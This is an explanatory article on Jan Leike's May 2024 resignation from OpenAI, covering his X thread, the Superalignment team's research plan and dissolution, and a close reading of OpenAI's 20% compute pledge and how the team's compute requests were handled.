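# Jan Leike's May 2024 claim that OpenAI put products before safety culture

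## Jan Leike, the Superalignment team and how it ended

Jan Leike is a machine-learning researcher who led work on AI alignment at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, until May 2024. On 17 May, the day after his last day, he gave his reasons for resigning in a thread of 13 posts on X. He wrote that the company's "safety culture and processes" had "taken a backseat to shiny products". For the previous ten months, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, had jointly led the Superalignment team, which worked on how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Both men left in the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

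Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. This differs from making them capable, since a system can be very good at a task and still do something its makers did not want. Compute is the capacity of the specialised chips (GPUs) that companies use to train and run AI models, and a research group that is short of it cannot run its larger experiments. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a single AI system about as capable as people across most intellectual work. The definition is loose, and an Associated Press story carried by Newsday also included machines that can merely do "many things as well as people can". The "super" in the Superalignment team's name refers to superintelligence, which lies beyond AGI.

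### Leike's career

Leike took his doctorate at the Australian National University, in the theory of reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards. He then spent four years at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. There he prototyped reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), according to *Jan Leike*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns from those comparisons to predict which answers people will prefer, and the developers train the first model to give answers that the second predicts people will like. Leike moved to OpenAI in early 2021 and worked on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, then on ChatGPT and the alignment of GPT-4.

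His research therefore contributed a good deal to OpenAI having a product to sell. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a podcast interview from the month the team launched, Leike told Filan (2023) that RLHF had made models much more valuable commercially, and that this gave AI companies a reason to pay for alignment research.

Leike had also sounded supportive of OpenAI's work. On joining the company he posted that he loved its work on reward modelling, and in December 2022 he wrote that he was "optimistic about our alignment approach", as quoted in VentureBeat's *Is OpenAI's superalignment team dead in the water after two key departures*. He told Filan that he had become more optimistic by July 2023. But he was talking about the technical problem, which he thought very tractable, and his optimism about it is not evidence of how he rated the company's management.

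### A nonprofit board above a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit business under the nonprofit's control, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*. Building the most advanced models costs billions of dollars a year, and that money has to come from investors such as Microsoft. Hetzner (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* that keeping those investors meant constantly delivering results ahead of rivals like Google. A nonprofit board thus had the final say over a company that needed successful products to keep raising money. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made the commercial side of the organisation much larger.

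A year later, the board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and removed Greg Brockman, the president, as chairman. Sutskever was one of four directors who voted to dismiss Altman, and he gave Altman the news. Helen Toner, another of the four, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes "on multiple occasions" and had not told it in advance about ChatGPT's release (Lazzaro, 2024, *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*). Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, answered that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of near-daily contact.

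The dismissal was reversed after OpenAI's staff rebelled and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, negotiated Altman's return. Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part, and he and several of the other directors involved gave up their seats. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business, which became a public benefit corporation in a recapitalisation in October 2025.

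### What the team was for

OpenAI launched the Superalignment team four months before the board crisis. In the team's announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever asked how people can make sure that AI systems much smarter than they are follow human intent. RLHF works only as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Leike gave Filan the example of an AI system doing research on the scale of millions of human workers. Nobody could read all of its output, and reviewers would miss important errors in the part they did read.

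The team did not plan to solve this directly. It wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, and then hand the harder problem over to it. The announcement divided the work on that first system into steps:

1. Find a way to train it on tasks that people struggle to judge. One route was to have AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems, which researchers call scalable oversight. The team also wanted to understand how a model carries over what it learned on tasks people can check to tasks they cannot.
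2. Check the result, by automating the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings.
3. Test the whole procedure by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the methods caught them.

If this worked, the automated researcher would help to align a better version of itself, which would align the next, and so on up to superintelligence. Leike conceded to Filan that it was "somewhat crazy" to use AI to solve a problem that building AI creates, but he still thought it was the best plan available. One attraction was that a laboratory could add automated researchers faster than human ones, by buying more GPUs. Leike called this turning compute into alignment, and it is why OpenAI launched the team with a pledge of 20% of the compute it had secured.

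The team aimed to solve the core technical problems in four years, by mid-2027. Leike told Filan that after two years the team should have a good idea of which techniques would align the automated researcher, and that after three years the researcher itself should be mostly done. He added that the timetable depended on the models. The team had tried to get useful alignment research out of GPT-4, but it was not smart enough.

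The team was small for its task. It had about 20 people in July 2023, and Leike expected perhaps 30 by the end of the year and thought it would probably never exceed a hundred. OpenAI's earlier alignment team had consisted of two groups, one for aligning the company's best current models and one for problems that did not exist yet. After ChatGPT became popular, the work on current models spread to many other teams and involved more than a hundred people, possibly hundreds. The Superalignment team inherited the work on future problems. Leike told Filan that the name was not meant to belittle the other work, which he considered important. This division matters for interpreting his later complaint, because his direct experience of being short of resources came from the work on future problems, while other teams handled the larger effort on ChatGPT and its successors.

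He had also thought about commercial pressure well before he resigned. He told Filan he worried about a case where a model was probably aligned, but a few experts were still uneasy and every week of delay lost a great deal of money. The experts would ask for another week, get inconclusive test results, and ask for one more. At the time, he proposed a technical remedy, which was to get so good at measuring alignment that the argument would never arise.

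### From launch to dissolution

The main dates are these:

- 5 July 2023: OpenAI announces the Superalignment team, with Sutskever and Leike as its heads.
- 17 November 2023: The nonprofit board fires Altman. He is reinstated as chief executive on 21 November.
- 14 May 2024, a Tuesday: OpenAI (2024) announces that Sutskever is leaving and that Jakub Pachocki will replace him as chief scientist. The company had presented a new model, GPT-4o, the day before. Late that night Leike posts two words on X: "I resigned".
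- 16 May 2024: Leike's last day at OpenAI.
- 17 May 2024: Leike publishes his thread. OpenAI confirms that it has disbanded the team.
- 18 May 2024: Altman and Brockman publish a joint reply.

Reports disagree about when Leike resigned. Business Insider's *Sam Altman gracefully thanked his OpenAI cofounder who quit* (2024) puts his post on Tuesday night, hours after Sutskever's announcement, and Hetzner also gives Tuesday. Some other accounts give Wednesday 15 May. Time zones probably explain the gap, since late evening on Tuesday in California is already Wednesday on the East Coast and in Europe. Mobile World Live's *Former OpenAI safety co-lead joins rival Anthropic* places the resignation a day before the thread, which matches his last day at work rather than the day he announced he was leaving. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, dates the announcement to Friday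 17 May, two days after Sutskever's. That cannot be right, because Hetzner's article about the resignation appeared on the Wednesday morning. Kahn seems to have treated the resignation and the thread as one event.

Leike gave no public explanation between his two-word post and the thread. When Sutskever left, he wrote that he trusted OpenAI to make AGI safe and good for people, and that he was going to work on a project that mattered to him personally. Three days later, Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with the leadership over the company's core priorities and that the disagreement had reached a breaking point, as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Sutskever's warm farewell is weak evidence against Leike's account. According to a Bloomberg report summarised in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Dissolves ‘Superalignment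 Team,’ Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization*, Sutskever left after disagreeing with Altman about the pace of AI development, and his departure was the last straw for Leike.

By then Sutskever had been largely absent for six months. Kahn, who spoke to half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team, reported that Sutskever never returned to work or helped direct the team after the board crisis. That would have left Leike in sole charge for more than half of the team's existence. The team had also lost members, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, a contributor to the launch announcement, whom OpenAI had reportedly fired for leaking information.

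It is less clear when OpenAI decided to end the team. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit (1)* (2024) reported the company's explanation that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported that, according to the company, this change had begun "weeks ago". According to Kahn, OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining staff only after Leike resigned that their team was finished and that they would move to other parts of the company. Both accounts could be true if managers had started to merge the work into other teams and the resignations made the decision final. OpenAI had a reason to prefer the earlier date, because it makes the breakup look planned rather than like a collapse. But that date does not clearly help the company against Leike, since it would mean that his team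 was already losing its independence while he still ran it.

Whichever date is right, the team lasted a little over ten months of a four-year plan. It published some research, including a December 2023 paper on getting a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. It never reached the first checkpoint Leike had described, which was due in mid-2025, so its end doesn't show whether the plan would have worked.

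Alignment research at OpenAI went on without the team. John Schulman, another co-founder, became its scientific lead, and other safety staff stayed where they were. Google and Meta had also broken up or scattered safety and responsibility teams, Axios noted, and all three companies argued that such work does more good when spread through the organisation than when confined to a separate team. Critics answered that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and be present when leaders make decisions. Leike's complaint complicates the critics' argument a little, because he had a dedicated team, a co-founder as his partner and a public promise of compute, and still said he could not get what the work needed.

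On 28 May 2024 Leike announced that he had joined Anthropic, a rival AI company founded by former OpenAI staff, to continue the same line of research. He now co-leads its Alignment Science team, which gives him a professional stake in how the two companies compare.

Leike wrote in his thread that his team had struggled to get compute, that OpenAI had put products before safety culture and processes, and that the company was not on course to be ready for AGI.

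## What the resignation thread said

Leike's thread is under 400 words long, and less than half of it is complaint. *OpenAI*, a long post by the blogger thezvi about that week's departures, reprinted it in full. Most people saw only excerpts in news stories, some of which dropped Leike's hedges or mixed his words with other reporting. The exact wording affects which claims Leike can fairly be held to and which ones OpenAI has to answer.

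### The 13 posts in order

The first four posts are a farewell. Leike wrote that the day before had been his last as "head of alignment, superalignment lead, and executive". He said that in about three years his team had launched InstructGPT, which he called the first large language model trained with RLHF, and published the first work on scalable oversight of such models. He also credited the team with pioneering automated interpretability, which uses one AI model to explain the inner workings of another, and methods for supervising a strong model with a weaker one. In the third post he thanked his colleagues, inside and outside the team, and praised OpenAI's talent. In the fourth he called leaving one of the hardest things he had ever done, because the problem his team worked on was so urgent.

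The criticism begins in the fifth post. Leike wrote that he had joined OpenAI because he thought it would be the best place in the world for this research, but had disagreed with its leaders over priorities for "quite some time".

In the sixth post he wrote that "much more of our bandwidth" should go into getting ready for the next generations of models. He named eight areas:

- security
- monitoring
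- preparedness, OpenAI's word for measuring and guarding against dangerous capabilities
- safety
- adversarial robustness, meaning how well a model withstands inputs designed to make it misbehave
- "(super)alignment"
- confidentiality
- societal impact

Leike added "related topics" and did not define any of the topics he listed. Only "(super)alignment" was his own team's subject, so Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) is too narrow on this post when it describes the thread as a complaint about underinvestment in the team's work.

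In the seventh post, Leike wrote that these problems were "quite hard to get right" and that he was concerned "we aren't on a trajectory to get there". In the eighth, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" over the past few months. The team was sometimes "struggling for compute", he wrote, and it was getting "harder and harder" to do the research.

In the ninth post, he returned to the company as a whole, calling building smarter-than-human machines "inherently dangerous" and writing that OpenAI carried an enormous responsibility on behalf of humanity. In the famous tenth post, he wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" over "the past years". That post opens with "But", which connects it to the ninth, so Leike was accusing OpenAI of falling short of a responsibility it had taken on.

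In the eleventh post, Leike wrote that "we" were long overdue in getting serious about the implications of AGI and had to prepare for them, since only then could AGI benefit all of humanity. That last phrase echoes OpenAI's mission. In the twelfth post, he wrote that OpenAI "must become a safety-first AGI company".

In the thirteenth post, Leike told OpenAI's staff to "feel the AGI", a phrase Sutskever had used to warn colleagues about the risks, and to act with the gravity their work called for. He believed they could "ship" the cultural change OpenAI needed, using the software industry's word for releasing a product. He wrote that he and the world were counting on them.

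### Facts, judgements, forecasts and demands

Leike's most straightforward factual claim is that his team sometimes struggled for compute, which he was in a position to know because he ran the team. He limited the claim to "the past few months" and to "sometimes", which allows that the team had enough compute at other times. His phrase "harder and harder" describes a worsening trend as well as a shortage. His long disagreement with the leadership is also a matter of fact, though he did not say who had argued for what.

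The sentence about shiny products is the most quoted in the thread and makes the broadest charge, judging the whole company over "the past years". It also has the least support. Leike gave no example and did not qualify the sentence with "sometimes" or "I believe", though as an executive he had probably seen a good deal beyond his own team.

The complaint about compute is not enough to show that OpenAI put products before safety culture. A company could leave one research group short of GPUs for some months and still review every product carefully before launch, or it could fund alignment research generously and still rush its launches. Connecting the two complaints would take evidence that the team went short because products came first.

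"Taken a backseat" is also a relative claim. OpenAI could have hired more safety staff every year and still favored products whenever they conflicted with safety, so its total spending on safety would not settle whether Leike was right.

In the seventh post, Leike doubted that OpenAI was on course to get the eight areas right for "the next generations of models". He wrote "I am concerned", which expresses a worry rather than a prediction of failure. People often shorten this to a claim that OpenAI was not on course to be ready for AGI. That is a fair reading of the thread as a whole, but AGI comes up only four posts later, where he wrote that "we", which could mean OpenAI or the whole field, had been slow to take its implications seriously. The next generations of models are a nearer target than AGI, so his original claim is easier to check.

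Leike demanded more bandwidth, preparation and a safety-first company. Evidence can't prove or disprove a demand, though the last one implies that OpenAI was not putting safety first in May 2024. Readers could also accept his appeal but reject his account. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, shared the final post but said he did not endorse the rest of the thread, according to thezvi.

### What Leike left out

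Leike named no one in the thread. He said he disagreed with "OpenAI leadership", and thezvi found the absence of Altman's name conspicuous. Leike also didn't mention Sutskever, the board crisis or the closure of the team. The only OpenAI model he named was InstructGPT, which he mentioned with pride. He did not say which products were the shiny ones, and he described no unsafe release, skipped review or broken rule.

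Leike wrote that his team had struggled for compute, but he did not mention the 20 percent pledge or accuse OpenAI of breaking it.

These gaps are only weak evidence that Leike had nothing more to tell. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time restricted what departing staff could say, and he may have avoided naming former colleagues because he hoped to change their minds. But the thread can't prove its broadest claims, because Leike, though well placed to know, gave conclusions and very few details.

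### What other people added

Several claims that people now associate with the thread came from elsewhere. The clearest example is the compute pledge. The Decoder's *OpenAI's former AI alignment head slams company's lack of safety priorities* put it in the middle of its summary of Leike's posts and added that OpenAI had apparently not kept it. The article also said Leike called for more "computing bandwidth". He wrote only "bandwidth", which in office English usually means people's time and attention. On that reading, the sixth post is about where the whole company put its effort, including but not limited to compute. thezvi reproduced the thread accurately but summarised Leike as saying that OpenAI had broken its compute commitments.

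The reporting on the pledge began at about the same time as the thread and went on for almost two years:

- In May 2024 someone from the team told TechCrunch, in a report that thezvi quoted, that OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its compute and had often denied requests for a fraction of that.
- On 21 May, four days after the thread, Kahn reported from his anonymous sources that the team never got close to 20%. He also named executives who had a part in refusing its requests.
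- In April 2026 The New Yorker published much lower estimates of what the team had received. It also quoted Leike himself on the pledge, which he called "a pretty effective retention tool". thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, reproduced the passage.

This later reporting may well support Leike, but it should count as separate evidence. A reader who attributes all of it to the thread will count the same charge twice.

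Smaller changes of wording also altered the meaning. A photo caption in Newsday had Leike saying that "product safety" had taken a back seat, which sounds like a complaint about defective products, but he had contrasted safety with products. Matt Shumer, an AI entrepreneur whose reaction thezvi collected, took Leike to mean that OpenAI put capabilities ahead of safety research. Leike did not mention capabilities research, which makes models more powerful. He contrasted products with safety culture and processes. Goldman and Kahn misquoted a few words on the first day, such as "what you're doing" for "what you're building", but none of their errors changed any of his accusations.

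thezvi guessed that GPT-4o was among the shiny products. The guess is reasonable, but a complaint about "the past years" can't rest mainly on a model that was four days old.

### Questions that evidence could answer

Leike's charges are loose as he wrote them. Each can still become a question about what happened at OpenAI.

| Question | What would support Leike | What would count against him |
|---|---|---|
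| Had Leike and OpenAI's leaders disagreed about priorities well before he left? | Emails, messages or testimony that show him objecting earlier | Signs that the break was really about something else, such as Sutskever's departure |
| Did his team run short of compute in the months before May 2024, and did this hold up its research? | Refused or delayed requests, and experiments that the team dropped or shrank | Requests that OpenAI granted in full, or GPUs that the team left idle |
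| When safety work conflicted with a launch date or with revenue, which gave way, and did this change over the years? | Launches in several different years that went ahead before reviews or tests had finished | Launches that OpenAI delayed, cut back or cancelled because of safety findings |
| Was OpenAI doing enough in the eight areas to be ready for its next models? | Later models that reached users with problems OpenAI had said it must solve first | Safeguards that were ready, and worked, by the time those models came out |

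The compute question is the easiest to settle, because a company that rations GPUs should have records of who asked for them and who got them. Whether the team was short of compute is a separate question from whether OpenAI kept its pledge. OpenAI promised the 20% over four years, so it could have left the team badly short in the first year without breaking the promise. It could also have fallen behind on the promise while the team had all the GPUs it could use. If every research group was equally short, that would confirm what Leike wrote about his team but add little support for his larger point about products.

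Leike complained about both culture and processes, and the evidence for each is different. Documents can show whether OpenAI had a review procedure and followed it. Judging the culture requires evidence of a pattern, because one rushed or delayed launch in three years would not settle whether safety had taken a back seat. Evidence of whether people felt able to hold up a launch comes mostly from testimony, and those who testify often have a stake in the answer.

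Leike's forecast is the hardest of his claims to test because it described the course OpenAI was on in May 2024. If the company later changed course and did well, he could still have been right, and his resignation might have helped bring about the change. The absence of a disaster would prove little, since an unprepared company can be lucky. Readiness for AGI is even harder to judge because, as Axios reported, OpenAI's critics think the company has never clearly defined AGI or explained how it will know when it has achieved it. The best available standard is what OpenAI itself said it would have in place before releasing more capable models.

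### Altman's first reply

Altman answered the same day. He wrote that he was "super appreciative" of Leike's contributions to alignment research and safety culture. He agreed that "we have a lot more to do" and said OpenAI was committed to doing it. He promised a longer post, which he and Brockman published the next day.

Altman conceded very little by saying that OpenAI had a lot more to do, because a company that was on schedule with its safety work could say the same. He neither confirmed nor denied that the team had gone short of compute or that products had come before safety.

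## What the 20 percent computing pledge meant

Leike did not mention the 20 percent pledge in his thread, although he had helped write it. OpenAI worded the pledge in two slightly different ways in its July 2023 announcement. In the opening paragraph, it said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it added a time period, pledging that work on superintelligence alignment would get 20% of the compute "secured to date over the next four years".

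OpenAI did not promise to give the Superalignment team 20% of the company's compute, though people usually remember the pledge that way. Whether OpenAI broke the pledge depends on details it never specified.

### The wording

The words "secured to date" limit the pledge to compute that OpenAI had lined up by July 2023, excluding chips it bought later. If the company kept growing, a fifth of that compute could become a very small part of its total within a few years.

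"Secured" is vague, though. AI companies reserve data-centre capacity long before it comes online, so the compute OpenAI had secured may have included machines that were not yet running. In that case, the pledge amounted to more than a fifth of the chips then in use, and some of it could only arrive later. OpenAI did not say how much compute it had secured in chips, hours or dollars.

The four years run to July 2027. OpenAI could have meant that it would set aside a fifth of its machines throughout that period, or that it would use up a fixed quantity of computing by the end of it.

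OpenAI pledged the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence rather than to one team. It called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but expected "many teams to contribute", including by scaling new methods up to deployment. OpenAI described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on the safety of current models like ChatGPT and on risks such as misuse, disinformation and bias, so the pledge covered much less than everything a company might call safety.

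Journalists interpreted the sentence differently from the start. The Decoder took it to mean 20% of "today's secured computing power". The South China Morning Post wrote of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which seems to include future capacity. In an opinion piece for The Information, the entrepreneur Liron Shapira wrote that OpenAI would dedicate 20% of its compute resources to the team, without mentioning a cut-off date or other teams. Leike also used shorthand, writing "20% of compute is not a small amount" in a post quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

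### How OpenAI might have spread the 20%

The team did not know how to read the pledge either. One of Kahn's sources said that there were never clear metrics for calculating the 20%, and that nobody told the team which of several schedules OpenAI had in mind. The source described three:

- 20% in each of the four years. OpenAI would set aside a fifth of its July 2023 machines and leave them with this work until mid-2027.
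- 5% in each of the four years. The yearly shares would add up to 20%, so the whole pledge would come to a fifth of a single year's computing.
- 1% or 2% in each of the first three years, and most of the commitment in the fourth.

The first schedule is the most natural reading. A company that gives a team a fifth of its office space for four years means a fifth of the building throughout, not a twentieth each year. OpenAI's opening paragraph also does not suggest instalments.

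A late start would have made some sense, however, because the team planned to use "vast amounts of compute" only once it had its automated researcher. Leike expected that to take about three years, so the heaviest use would have come in the fourth year. But 1% or 2% may not have been enough to build the researcher in the first place. If OpenAI did intend to wait, it is also hard to see why it would not have told the people who had to plan the research.

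### An illustrative example

The figures below are invented, because OpenAI has not said how large its GPU fleet was in July 2023. Suppose the fleet was 100 units in the first year of the pledge and tripled every year, to 300 in the second, 900 in the third and 2,700 in the fourth. The table shows how many units each reading of the pledge would set aside, with the share of that year's fleet in brackets. The first row is the popular reading, 20% of whatever OpenAI has at the time.

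| Reading | Year 1 (fleet of 100) | Year 2 (300) | Year 3 (900) | Year 4 (2,700) | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the current fleet | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 540 (20%) | 800 |
| 20% of the July 2023 fleet each year | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 80 |
| 5% of the July 2023 fleet each year | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) | 20 |
| 1% of the July 2023 fleet for three years, then the rest | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) | 1 (0.1%) | 17 (0.6%) | 20 |

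The popular version would provide ten times as much computing power as the most natural reading of what OpenAI wrote, and forty times as much as the least generous readings. Slower growth would narrow the first gap, as would large contracts already signed by July 2023. For example, if OpenAI had 100 units running and another 200 on firm order for the second year, a fifth of its secured compute would be 20 units in the first year and 60 from the second year on.

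Any percentage in this dispute therefore needs a denominator. Suppose the team had 6 units of compute in the second year. A critic could say it had 2% of OpenAI's compute, a tenth of what the public thought the company had promised. On the most natural reading of the pledge, the team would have 30% of what it was due. A defender who preferred the 5% schedule could say the same 6 units were slightly more than OpenAI owed.

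The same problem affects the best-known estimate of what the team received, the 1–2% that Tech Brew took from The New Yorker's April 2026 article. If that is a share of the July 2023 fleet, it means 1 or 2 units, which meets only the last schedule in the table. If it is a share of the compute OpenAI had at the time, it amounts to more units as the fleet grows, which helps the company. To match the 5 units in the 5% schedule, the fleet would have to be 2.5 times its July 2023 size for a 2% share, or 5 times for a 1% share. To match 20 units, it would have to be 10 to 20 times that size.

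The team existed for only ten months. A fleet that tripled smoothly over a year would have grown about 2.5 times by then, so a team with a steady 2% of it would have reached 5 units only as OpenAI closed the team. With 1%, it would never have reached 5 units. The fleet is very unlikely to have grown fast enough for 2% of it to equal 20 units within ten months. If the estimate is right, it is hard to reconcile with a promise to give the team 20% from the first year, and probably with a promise of 5% a year as well.

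Kahn's sources told him that the team never had anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. If the compute was meant for the team, that rules out the most natural schedule. OpenAI could still have promised to provide the compute later, or promised it to many teams, as long as the others used enough of it on superintelligence alignment to make up the difference.

### The senators' question and OpenAI's answer

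On 22 July 2024, two months after the team ended, Senators Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety and employment practices (U.S. Senate, 2024). They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its promise to give AI safety research "20 percent of its computing resources" and, if so, what steps it had taken or would take. If not, they asked what percentage it was dedicating.

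The senators cited both the 2023 announcement and Kahn's article, but their paraphrase of the pledge dropped the words "secured to date", which made the promised amount much larger. They also broadened its purpose from superintelligence alignment to AI safety research, so more work could count toward it.

OpenAI replied within about two weeks in a letter from its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, according to Council's *OpenAI Reaffirms Commitment to AI Safety Following New Lawmaker Concerns*. Kwon told the senators that OpenAI had promised AI safety at least a fifth of the computing resources it "had secured", over a "multi-year period". He said that the commitment "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", not only to one team, and that OpenAI continued to uphold it.

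Altman made the same point in public on 1 August, in a post that Dataconomy (2024) reproduced. He wrote that OpenAI was committed, "as we said last july", to giving at least 20% of "the computing resources" to safety efforts across the entire company. The wording had by then changed several times:

| Who and when | 20% of what | Over what period | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, July 2023 | Compute secured to date | The next four years | Superintelligence alignment, with many teams contributing |
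| The senators, July 2024 | OpenAI's computing resources | Not stated | Research on AI safety |
| Kwon's reply, summer 2024 | At least 20% of the resources OpenAI "had secured" | "Multi-year" | AI safety across the company |
| Altman's post, August 2024 | At least 20% of "the computing resources" | Not stated | Safety efforts across the company |

Kwon's answer is partly consistent with the 2023 announcement. He was right that OpenAI had not reserved the compute for one team, since the announcement said that many teams would contribute. He also kept the announcement's limit to compute already secured, and he described its four-year period more vaguely as "multi-year."

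The purpose of the computing is harder to reconcile with the original promise. Kwon's letter fits that promise if by AI safety he meant superintelligence alignment, wherever in the company people worked on it. If he also meant the safety of ChatGPT and its successors, OpenAI had later widened the pledge, and Altman's phrase "safety efforts across the entire company" suggests that it had. OpenAI could then count work it was already doing in July 2023, so it might have met some or all of the target without adding any GPUs.

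Kwon's claim about what OpenAI "always intended" also came late. Kahn asked the company for comment in May, before he published his report, and OpenAI did not respond, though that was an obvious time to say that the compute was not only for the team. The company may have had other reasons for staying silent. Still, the people who worked with the team clearly understood the pledge differently.

The senators had been imprecise about both the purpose and the amount of the pledged compute, and Kwon's letter answered in OpenAI's favor on both. He accepted their wide definition of the purpose but returned to the narrow definition of the amount. In the illustrative fleet, the senators were asking in the summer of 2024 about 60 units for the coming year, and Kwon was confirming 20 units, or 5, or perhaps 1. A reader who had not studied the 2023 wording would have taken his reply for a simple yes.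 The senators had asked for a percentage only if the answer was no, so OpenAI also avoided having to give one. They had also asked for concrete steps, but Kwon described none in his answer on compute.

### Whether OpenAI has accounted for the pledge

OpenAI appears never to have published an accounting of the pledge. A useful one would state how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which kinds of work count towards the 20%, and how much compute that work used each year. None of this information is public as of December 2026.

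OpenAI seems to have kept advertising the pledge. *Superalignment Research Commitment*, an entry in ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' published policies, includes an extract from an OpenAI safety page as it stood in May 2026. There, OpenAI says it has set up a Superalignment team and is "committing 20% of our compute" to the problem. OpenAI had dissolved that team two years earlier, so the page was probably just out of date, but it presented the looser and more generous version of the pledge, with no time period and no explanation of how OpenAI measured the 20 percent.

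A different 20% figure, easily confused with the pledge, appeared in August 2026. OpenAI had paused some training of its newest models and expanded the systems that monitor them for dangerous behaviour. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company said this monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference (running models, as opposed to training them) that it covers. OpenAI did not say how much of its total compute it monitors, so the share that goes to safety cannot be calculated from this figure.

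Whether such monitoring counts towards the pledge depends on which wording applies. It would count as a safety effort under Kwon's wording, but OpenAI's 2023 announcement was about research on aligning superintelligence, and routine monitoring is at best a borderline case of that. In the fourth year of the illustrative example, monitoring just 100 of the 2,700 units would use 20 units. If that counted, it would be enough to meet the most natural reading of the pledge for that year without any alignment research.

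Altman said in the same month, in an interview that thezvi quoted, that OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring, but he gave no figure. He spoke about a month into the pledge's fourth year, when OpenAI would provide most of the compute if it had always planned to deliver late. In the example, the company would then have to provide 17 units, or 0.6% of its fleet. OpenAI could still deliver that much before July 2027, but without published figures nobody outside the company could tell whether it had.

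## How computing power was requested, refused and measured

OpenAI has published no figures on how much compute the Superalignment team had, so the evidence comes from people who asked for GPUs and the journalists they spoke to.

### The quarterly budget and flex requests

A company like OpenAI has a limited stock of GPUs at any moment, and getting more takes months or years. A chip that is running one team's experiment can't also train the next model or answer ChatGPT's users. OpenAI therefore rationed its GPUs. Kahn described the process from what his anonymous sources told him:

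1. OpenAI set a regular compute budget and reassessed it every quarter. The Superalignment team's share of this budget was far below the promised 20%.
2. When researchers had a new project between budgeting meetings, they could ask for flex compute, meaning GPU capacity on top of what the budget gave them.
3. Senior people decided whether to grant the request. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved.
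4. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the Superalignment team the answer, which was routinely no.

McGrew delivered the refusals, but Kahn does not say who made the final decisions or whether Altman took part in them. Neither McGrew nor Murati responded to Kahn, so the article does not include their accounts.

The 20 percent pledge ought to have appeared in the quarterly budget. If OpenAI had set aside a fifth of its July 2023 machines for this work, the team would have had little need to ask for extra capacity between rounds. On Kahn's account, the four-year pledge had no fixed place in the quarterly process. OpenAI could have written it into any of the three or four budget rounds held while the team existed.

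Flex compute matters to researchers because experiments come in bursts. Suppose a test needs 1,000 GPUs for a week, or 7,000 GPU-days. A team with only 20 GPUs would need 350 days to do the same amount of computing, and it would have to wait for the result before designing the next test. If the model is very large, 20 GPUs may not have enough memory to train it at all. A team can therefore have enough GPU-days over a year and still be unable to run its biggest experiments.

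After a refusal, the team presumably had to shrink the experiment, drop it or wait for the next quarterly round. That wait could last three months, more than a quarter of the time the team existed. One of Kahn's sources said that the lack of compute stymied the team's more ambitious ideas. Kahn didn't say what those ideas were, so it is hard to judge how much the refusals set back the team's research.

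He also didn't say how many requests there were, how large they were or how often other teams were refused. If executives turned down most flex requests from every team, the refusals would show that GPUs were scarce, but not that OpenAI treated this team worse than others. His sources do rule out the possibility that the team had used up its promised share and was asking for more.

### Who described the shortage

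TechCrunch relied on one person from the team, while Kahn had about six sources. Five backed Leike's account and said that access to computing power got worse after the board crisis in November. One disagreed about the timing, saying the team had been short of computing power from the beginning. If that source was right, Leike's phrase "the past few months" understated how long the problem had lasted.

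The New Yorker's estimate of 1–2% came almost two years later. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) credits the story to Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz and dates it to 6 April 2026. According to Tech Brew, they also reported that this compute was on the oldest hardware. Tech Brew does not say who supplied the figure, how it was calculated or how OpenAI responded to it.

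| Account | Who it came from | What it says about compute |
|---|---|---|
| Leike's thread, May 2024 | Leike, under his own name | The team was "sometimes" short in its last few months |
| TechCrunch, May 2024 | One unnamed person from the team | OpenAI often denied requests for a fraction of the promised 20% |
| Kahn, May 2024 | About six unnamed people familiar with the team's work | Nothing close to 20% of the July 2023 total, and routine refusals of flex requests |
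| The New Yorker, April 2026, as reported by Tech Brew | Not stated by Tech Brew | Around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware |

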